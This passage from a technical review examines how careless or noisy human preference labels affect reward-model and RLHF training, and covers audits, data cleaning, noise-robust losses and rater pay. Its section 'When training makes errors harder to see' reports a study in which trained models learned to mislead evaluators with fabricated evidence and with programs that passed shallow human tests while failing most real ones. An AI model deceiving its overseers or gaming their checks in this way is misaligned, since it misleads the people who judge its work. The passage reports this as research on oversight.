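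When the label error rate was below 30%, raising it by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Xu and colleagues cite the 30-point drop without saying that it occurred at error rates above 40%, which makes training seem more sensitive to label errors than it is. Even at a 45% error rate, the trained model won more than half of the comparisons.

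Guessing produces such high error rates only when raters guess on most items:

| Finding | Wrong labels | Equivalent careless share |
|---|---|---|
| Wu: margin halves, smaller model | 16.3% | 33% |
| Wu: margin halves, larger model | 32.6% | 65% |
| Shen and colleagues: accuracy starts to suffer | 30% to 40% | 60% to 80% |
| Gao and colleagues: win rate drops steeply | Above 40% | Above 80% |

Much of the disagreement comes from researchers measuring different things. Margins change even when few labels are guesses, while accuracy and win rates can stay high until guesses far outnumber careful labels.

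The effect of model size is less clear. Wu's larger model kept its margin longer than the smaller one, which Wu suggests may mean that still larger models tolerate more errors. But in tests by Shen and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model kept 79% of its best accuracy on Anthropic's data, while a 1-billion-parameter model kept 90%. A version of the larger model that its developer had already trained on human feedback kept 93%, so earlier training may matter more than size.

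The clarity of the pairs and the amount of data also matter. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove that, under certain assumptions, training can still succeed with an error rate of up to one half minus a term proportional to

((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N)

Here N is the number of training examples, and γ measures how tightly examples of the same kind cluster together. As N grows, the tolerable error rate approaches 50%. Raising N from 1,000 to 100,000 makes the square root nearly eight times smaller. If the clusters are loose, γ is small and training needs far more data. Im and Li found the expected differences between datasets when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on statements about personality and behaviour. These statements are much simpler than pairs of long chatbot answers.

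In newer experiments with larger models or more data, reward models were also robust to random errors. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels on a seven-point scale with random ones, which corresponds directly to careless rating, so the replacement rate needs no doubling. Replacing 25% of the labels made no clear difference to an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and the model still learned something useful at 50%. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that a trend found with noise-free labels persisted when 33.6% of 300,000 labels were wrong, though the researchers suspect that the trend takes more comparisons to appear clearly with noisy labels.

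*PaTaRM* (2025) reports that a new kind of reward model reached a higher peak with 10% to 20% of labels swapped than with none. The researchers suggest that mild noise stops the model from settling on superficial patterns. Wu found the reverse for length, so this benefit may be specific to the PaTaRM model. With 50% of labels swapped, the paper's standard Bradley-Terry model fell to chance, as the formula requires. The new model did better, but it must have drawn on something other than the labels, such as its written scoring criteria or what it had learned earlier.

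Studies of training on problems with checkable answers also disagree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that most models did almost as well when 30% of the answers in the key were wrong as when none were, and that one family of models tolerated 70% on mathematics and science. The title of *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) states the opposite conclusion. Neither result transfers easily to preference labels, because a wrong preference label always favours the worse of two outputs, while a wrong entry in an answer key rewards the model only if it produces that same wrong answer.

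### Errors that lean one way

Most of these experiments used errors with no consistent direction. Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of error, two of which were more common on close pairs, and found that all three did similar harm when the error rate was the same. They concluded that the error rate matters more than the type. But none of the three systematically favoured a feature such as length, so the conclusion doesn't cover shortcut labels.

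Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, tested systematic labeling errors. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's data, swapping labels based on length so that the model learned to prefer shorter answers. Once the swap rate reached 20%, a training method designed to withstand noisy labels did worse than the ordinary method it was meant to improve. This supports the derivation's conclusion that labels based on a shortcut need different treatment from guesses. Raters usually prefer longer answers, however, so the size of the effect may differ with their labels.

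Some systematic errors do little harm. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, shifting every label by one step on the seven-point scale barely changed the results, because the model learned where each step began. A rater who writes "much better" where others write "better" still prefers the same answer as they do, while a rater who picks the longer answer often prefers a different one.

In all of these experiments, the researchers changed the labels with software. They didn't measure whether any rater had read the outputs, so their careless shares are converted from error rates rather than observed. *ResponseRank* (2025) comes closer to observing raters' behavior, because it trains reward models on how long raters took as well as what they chose. It treats a quick choice as a sign of a strong preference. Response times also rose with text length, with a typical correlation of 0.47 for the same rater.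 In examining why comparing times across raters might cause problems, the researchers suggested that consistently fast raters may give poor labels. If so, the method would treat some careless choices as strong preferences. The researchers had no separate measure of diligence to test this.

### Length and confidence in human judgements

Studies show that people do favour the features that a shortcut would follow. In the clearest test of length, *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote legal documents at three intended levels of quality and 51 practising lawyers compared them. The lawyers chose the better document 66.9% of the time, but the better documents also tended to be longer.

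To separate length from quality, Yang and colleagues lengthened the lower-quality document in some pairs until it was the longer one, and returning lawyers made 300 comparisons of these pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the original advantage over chance was associated with length. If the same share applies to the overall result, length would account for about 11 of the 16.9 percentage points above 50%, and everything else for about six. Lawyers would then choose the better document only about 45% of the time when it was shorter, which closely resembles the reversal in the derivation.

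The lawyers may not have been using a shortcut. A longer document can cover more exceptions and risks, as Yang and colleagues note, and rewriting the weaker document at greater length may have improved it. The median time per comparison was 1.92 minutes, enough to read about 480 words at 250 words a minute, and the researchers suggest that some of this speed could come from rules of thumb such as favouring length. But each lawyer compared the same three documents in all three possible pairs, so they had already seen both documents by the third comparison. The short times are therefore only weak evidence of low effort.

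The preferred answers were also longer in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), which compared answers to clinical cases. Answers that won more often tended to score worse on qualities critical to safety. *compar:IA* (2026), written by the organisers of the French government's public chatbot comparison site, acknowledges that some users may not read both answers and may judge by length, tone or formatting. The paper presents this as a possible bias that was not measured.

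Removing the effect of length from the reward model altogether would discard some genuine preferences. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which two ways of reducing the link between reward and length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters wanted the longer answer.

Raters can also mistake confidence for accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to answer either cautiously or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Crowd workers marked errors in the answers, and the researchers marked a sample for comparison. The workers missed some factual errors in general, and more in the assertive answers. In the cautious answers, they reported more factual errors than usual, although the researchers found fewer. Across all the answers, assertiveness and overall quality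 ratings had a correlation of 0.68.

The workers were probably not clicking at random. In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues had planted answers to the wrong question as attention checks, and workers rated them below the other answer more than 97% of the time. However, a rater who only skims can see that an answer is about the wrong subject, while spotting a false statement may require looking it up, so a rater could pass these checks and still judge facts by tone. The researchers served as the experts and knew what they were testing, so their markings may not have been fully neutral.

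Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which was trained on a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than other models whose answers received similar quality ratings. This fits the idea that training on human preferences makes models sound more confident. But the models differed in many other ways, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

### When training makes errors harder to see

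In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested more directly what happens when a model learns to satisfy imperfect checks. They trained 7-billion-parameter models either to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice, or to write programs that solve difficult problems. People then judged outputs from before and after training. Both tasks had known correct answers, so the researchers could count how often people approved wrong ones.

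| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, evaluators with no time limit | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, votes from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, simulated human checks | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people's overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. After training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their made-up evidence was more convincing. One program passed every test its human judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The version written before training had passed 58.3%.

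The time limits of three minutes for each question and ten for each program applied to the people who judged the finished models, not to the people whose judgements trained them. For the questions, the increase was about as large when the reward came from evaluators with no time limit (24.1 points) as when it came from casual votes (23.5 points). Giving raters more time therefore may not prevent the problem.

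The programming experiment is better evidence about shallow checks. In a pilot, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model whenever a program passed the two easiest tests. This reward agreed with human judgements almost as well as one person's judgements agreed with another's. When the researchers rewarded correct outputs instead, training improved accuracy, and the remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the misleading errors came from weak checks in the reward rather than from training in general.

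Unlike the noise experiments, this one measured effort, but only among the people who judged the models before and after training. They spent an average of 558 seconds on each program from the trained model, up from 540 before training, and wrote slightly more tests. On the questions, they used the full three minutes in both cases, which is weaker evidence of effort because the limit would have hidden any wish to spend longer. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which would take 15 minutes to read in full.

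An auditor who looked only at working time would have seen no decline in diligence while approvals became much less reliable. The auditor could also have missed the change by testing raters with gold items, which contain known errors, if those errors came from the earlier model. Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a person wrote, but after training they could pass every test that person wrote. A company that plants errors to test its raters therefore needs to take some of them from its newest model.

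## After a flag: removing, down-weighting or paying raters

Suppose 15 of 100 raters are careless, and a test catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. On average it flags 12 careless raters and 8.5 careful ones, so if a company dismissed everyone flagged, about 41% of the dismissals would be mistakes. If only five of the 100 were careless, the same test would flag an average of four careless raters and 9.5 careful ones, and about 70% of the flags would be wrong.

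### Adding a second signal

A second test helps most if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. With two such tests, each with the error rates above, the 100 raters divide as follows:

| Result | Careless raters | Careful raters | Share who are careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed both tests | 9.6 | 0.9 | 92% |
| Failed one test | 4.8 | 15.3 | 24% |
| Passed both tests | 0.6 | 68.9 | 1% |

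A rater who fails only one test is probably careful. Dismissing only raters who fail both tests keeps nearly all the careful ones, but also keeps about a third of the careless ones. Dismissing anyone who fails either test would remove 16 careful raters.

The second test adds much less if it fails for the same reasons as the first. Suppose it flags 90% of the careless raters that the first test caught, but also half of the careful raters that the first test wrongly flagged. Then only 72% of those who fail both are careless. This could easily happen with a minimum reading time and a scrolling log, because a fast reader may fail both. Agreement with an expert and agreement with other raters have a similar problem, because a rater with unusual taste may fail both. Reading time and gold items make a better pair, since a fast reader can still get the gold items right.

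Ghafouri and colleagues suggest several ways to combine measures of a rater's consistency into one reliability score. One is a weighted average, and another takes the lowest measure, so that a single bad result disqualifies the rater. If four independent measures each wrongly failed 10% of careful raters, taking the lowest would disqualify 34% of those raters.

### Discarding, replacing or reversing labels

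The simplest response to a flag is to delete the rater's labels. If every rater in the first example supplied the same number of labels, this would remove about a fifth of the data and lower the careless raters' share from 15% to just under 4%. Replacing the deleted labels with labels from new, untested raters would raise that share to about 6%.

Deleting a flagged rater's labels also wastes careful work, because most careless raters read some of the items. In the coin-flip model, a label from a rater with commitment rate η carries η² times as much information about a close pair as a careful label. A thousand labels from someone who skips a fifth of the items (η = 0.8) carry about as much information as 640 careful ones.

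Reversing the labels is usually worse than deleting them, because random labels stay random and a careful rater's good labels become bad. Reversal helps only when a label is wrong more than half the time, as when a rater picks the longer answer on pairs where the shorter one is clearly better.

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested 13 ways of cleaning preference data. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model directly on the cleaned pairs, then scored its answers with a separate reward model. The most successful method removed a pair if more than half of six public reward models disagreed with its label.

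| Dataset | Score without cleaning | Disputed pairs removed | Disputed labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing pairs by majority vote gave higher scores on all four datasets than using GPT-4o as the only judge or removing a pair only when all six reward models disagreed with its label.

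These gains may have little to do with careless raters. Yeh and Li inspected 50 of the disputed pairs in HelpSteer2 and found that many had a poor prompt, such as a greeting or a vague question. A rater could have read both answers to such a prompt carefully and still not produced a useful label. The scores may also overstate how well the method works, because reward models both selected the data and scored the results, and they may share biases, such as one toward long answers. Yeh and Li acknowledge that they can't measure how many good labels they removed, since nobody knows which labels were wrong.

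Cai and Li removed whole raters instead of single pairs. They dropped the fifth of their simulated chatbot users who seemed least attentive and trained a model on the remaining choices. This raised the model's win rate against the starting model from 58% to 64% in one setting, but only from 67% to 68% in another. When the two models that wrote the answers were equally good, the method couldn't identify the careless users and removed people more or less at random. The win rate was 59% with or without the filter, so losing a fifth of the data apparently did little harm. Dropping too many users lowered the win rate, and the best share to drop was larger when more users were careless.

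### Weighting raters by estimated reliability

A company can also keep a doubtful rater's labels but give them less weight. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) did this with real raters, including the 227 who labelled MultiPref. They used Dawid and Skene's method to estimate each rater's reliability and the most likely winner of each pair, allowing for ties. They dropped the likely ties and gave more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agreed. A unanimous pair counted about 1.7 times as much as one that equally reliable raters split three to two.

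With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%. With a Qwen model and the same training method, the win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Most other combinations of model and training method improved, but some did not.

Much of the improvement may come from dropping close calls, so it doesn't show that the method found careless raters. The method classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under a simple vote. Huang and colleagues also tried removing the pairs on which raters had reported the least confidence. That raised the Llama model's win rate to 45.2%, about half of the full method's gain, without estimating anyone's reliability. The method also helped on HelpSteer2, where the researchers didn't know who had given which label and used each label's position in the list as a stand-in for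 the rater.

### Training with a loss that allows for noise

The third option is to keep every label and change the penalty that training tries to reduce. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard correction when each label has the same known probability ε of being wrong:

corrected penalty = [(1 − ε) × penalty for the recorded label − ε × penalty for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

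In the necklace example, the penalty was 0.31 for a label favouring the long answer and 1.31 for one favouring the short answer. If raters guess on 20% of items, ε is 10%, and the corrected penalties are 0.19 and 1.44. If all careful raters would choose the long answer, 90% of the labels favour it, and the average corrected penalty is 0.31, the same as without any errors.

The correction also restores reward margins that guessing has shrunk. When 90% of careful raters prefer an answer and raters guess on 40% of items, the answer gets 74% of the labels. With ε at 20%, the corrected penalty leads the model to a share of (0.74 − 0.20) / 0.60, which is 90%. However, the correction can't restore lost information. It divides by 1 − 2ε, which equals the commitment rate η, so a low η also magnifies chance variation in the labels, and at η = 0 the formula divides by zero.

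A simpler method, label smoothing, adds a fraction of the opposite label's penalty instead of subtracting it. This stops a model from becoming too confident about either label, but it shrinks the margins further. In the same example, the model would learn a share of 64%.

Neither method suits shortcut labels. If 70% of careful raters prefer the shorter answer, but raters pick the longer one without checking on 40% of items, the shorter answer gets 42% of the labels. Applying the correction with ε at 20% lowers its share to 37%, even further from the true 70%. In tests by Cho and colleagues, a training method that doesn't explicitly model label errors ranked answers more accurately than methods designed for noisy labels, whether labels were swapped at random or depending on length.

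A correction with two error rates can solve this problem. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses one rate for good answers that raters mark as bad and another for bad answers that they mark as good, and lets both rates vary from item to item. It is for ratings of single answers, but the same algebra works for whether the longer answer won. Careless raters who follow length never wrongly reject the longer answer, but they choose it 40% of the time when a careful rater would have chosen the shorter one. The longer answer has 58% of the labels, so its corrected share is (0.58 − 0.40) / 0.60, or 30%, which gives the shorter answer its original 70%.

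Pan and colleagues need a small set of audited labels to estimate the rates. They adjust the estimates until the corrected labels resemble the audited ones on similar prompts. An expert audit could supply this set, but the reward model would then also learn the expert's taste.

### Finding the bad labels during training

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) estimates a weight for each label while the model trains. The model first learns from all the labels. Labels that match its predictions keep a weight of 1, and labels that contradict its confident predictions get a lower weight. A label with a weight of 0.5 has no effect, and training treats a label with a weight of 0 as reversed. The model then trains again with the new weights.

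The researchers randomly swapped labels in about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model directly on them. They then used a reward model to compare this model's answers with those of a model trained in the ordinary way on the unswapped labels. A win rate of 50% means the two models were equally good.

| Training method | 10% swapped | 20% swapped | 30% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
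| Ordinary | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Correction with the true error rate | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO, an earlier method that corrects individual labels | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| The new label weights | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found that label smoothing was more robust than ordinary training. They measured how often a model ranked two answers correctly, a rate that can stay high while margins shrink.

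The last two methods beat ordinary training on clean labels, but not mainly by finding swapped labels. The new weights flagged only about 30% of the swapped labels, and also flagged 11% to 13% of the good ones. PLC-DPO did just as well, even though its corrections fell on swapped labels no more often than chance. Both methods also scored above 50% when no labels had been swapped, so some of their advantage must come from something else. Such weights are therefore a poor basis for deciding which raters to dismiss.

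A single label also contains too little information to identify a careless judgement on a close pair. Luo and colleagues calculate the lowest possible error rate for deciding whether a single label is genuine or reversed, if both are equally likely beforehand. The rate is 40% when 60% of careful raters prefer one answer, and 1% when 99% do. An auditor therefore has to combine many labels from the same rater.

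### What the reward model gains

Among these training results, only those of Pan and colleagues involve a separate reward model. The rest come from models trained directly on the pairs. Pan and colleagues report that their correction made reward models more accurate than other noise corrections did, and improved the language models trained with them. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) also reports good results for reward models trained on weighted data from real human preferences. Such weights are suited to a particular target, so a careful label can get a low weight because it is about the wrong subject.

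Cleaning can only recover the accuracy lost to careless labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, a reward model scored 84.3% on RewardBench, a standard test, when trained on clean labels and 75.7% when half of its labels were random. Replacing every random label with a careful one would therefore have raised the score by 8.6 points. Cleaning may help reward margins more, since Wu found that margins halved at swap rates that barely affected accuracy.

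Many studies of quality control train no model and measure only whether the remaining labels agree better with one another or with an expert, which can be misleading. Suppose 70% of raters sincerely prefer detailed answers and 30% prefer brief ones, and a filter based on agreement removes half of the second group. Two randomly chosen raters now agree 71% of the time instead of 58%, although no rater has become more careful. The share of labels for detailed answers rises from 70% to 82%, and the reward margin nearly doubles, from 0.85 to 1.54.

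### Paying by audit result

A company can also use audits to set pay. Liu and colleagues compare an all-or-nothing bonus for reaching a pass mark with pay that rises in proportion to the audit score. Their benchmark is a company that can observe the commitment rate directly, but a real company sees only a score from n audited labels, which depends partly on luck. Raters who dislike uncertain pay need extra money to accept it, so the company does worse than the benchmark.

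This shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with the bonus and 1/n with proportional pay, where n is the number of audited labels. Raising n from 100 to 400 cuts the shortfall to about 44% of its former size with the bonus and 25% with proportional pay. Liu and colleagues prove that no payment rule can shrink it faster than 1/n. These rates apply to large audits, so they don't show which scheme is cheaper for a small one.

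The bonus does worse because a rater has little reason to work much harder than the pass mark requires. If a fully careful rater matches 90% of repeated items and the company pays a bonus for matching at least 80%, a rater can be less than fully careful and still earn the bonus.

| Rater | Chance of the bonus, 50 repeats | Chance of the bonus, 500 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Fully careful | 99% | Almost 100% |
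| Skips 15% of items | 83% | 99% |

Skipping 15% of the items seriously endangers the bonus when the audit uses 50 repeats, but lowers the rater's chance of getting it by only about one percentage point when it uses 500. A more precise audit therefore lets the rater skip items until the true match rate is just above the mark. Liu, Cai and colleagues show that the same happens with gold items. The company can raise the mark, but more of the careful raters will then miss the bonus through bad luck.

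With proportional pay, each extra item the rater reads raises expected pay by the same amount. Suppose a rater would need an extra $80 a week to make careful work as worthwhile as guessing throughout. Care raises the match rate on repeats from 50% to 90%, so pay has to rise by at least $2 for each percentage point. An expert's review of close calls is less informative because care raises agreement only from 50% to 65%, so pay has to rise by at least $5.33 a point. With 50 audited labels, a careful rater's weekly pay would typically vary by chance by about $8 with the repeats and $36 with the expert.

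If raters cared only about their average pay, proportional pay would eliminate the shortfall, even with a single audited label. But people who depend on the work for rent probably mind a $36 swing. Paying for matches on repeats would also reward anyone who always picks the longer answer, so the score should include gold items where the longer answer is worse.

Liu and colleagues tested their payment schemes in calculations that assumed certain attitudes to money and effort. Hata, Krishna and colleagues found that workers didn't slack off under a low pass mark, which is some evidence that raters won't ease off, but only for quick judgements.

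### The case against removing people

In the example of detailed and brief answers, the filter removed sincere opinions, so the model overstated the majority's preference. Removing raters can also change judgements about safety, though Ghafouri and colleagues' figure of 18.6% of harm judgements is uncertain.

Slow readers are at a disadvantage even if their labels are excellent. Two 300-word answers take 2.4 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, but four minutes at 150, a plausible speed for someone reading in a second language. If raters are paid per comparison, the slower reader earns up to 40% less per hour for the same care. A three-minute timer would cut this rater off before they finished reading. Someone who copies a difficult sentence into a translation tool may also trigger several warnings, for copying text, leaving the window and taking a long time. An auditor who treats these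 warnings as independent evidence of cheating will be far too confident in that conclusion.

A company that dismissed every rater below a fixed reliability score would also lose many newcomers it had little evidence about. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the MultiPref raters with the lowest scores were mainly people who had labelled very few items, which made their scores unstable.

A wrong flag can also cost a rater money already earned. Liu, Cai and colleagues quote a worker on Outlier, a platform for AI training work, who wrote that people cheat and then "complain that they got kicked off and didn't get paid". But a company can't assume that everyone it removes has cheated. If it owed $200 to each of the 100 raters in the first example and withheld pay from everyone flagged, it would keep $4,100, including $1,700 owed to careful raters.

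A company can avoid much of this harm by using a flag to start a review. It could test each flagged rater on the 45 clear gold items, which catch about 80% of raters who skip a fifth of their work and wrongly fail 2.6% of careful ones. If this test's errors were unrelated to those of the first, about 0.2 careful raters per 100 would fail both, down from 8.5 after the first test alone. The review would take about 920 judgements, and about two of the 12 careless raters would pass it. A person should still hear appeals, because a rater who read everything but misunderstood the instructions could fail both tests.

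The review should include repeated items to protect raters with unusual views. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish variation caused by inconsistency from variation between people who each give stable answers. A rater who often disagrees with others but makes the same choices a week later may hold a real minority view, though the auditor still has to rule out a shortcut, which could also produce consistent choices.

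A company can also tell raters what it records, how the results affect their pay and how to appeal. Publishing an exact pass mark or minimum time makes it easier for raters to do just enough, but proportional pay has no pass mark to aim for. The company can explain its rules without revealing which items are tests. While it reviews a flag, it can pay for work already done and leave the disputed labels out of training.
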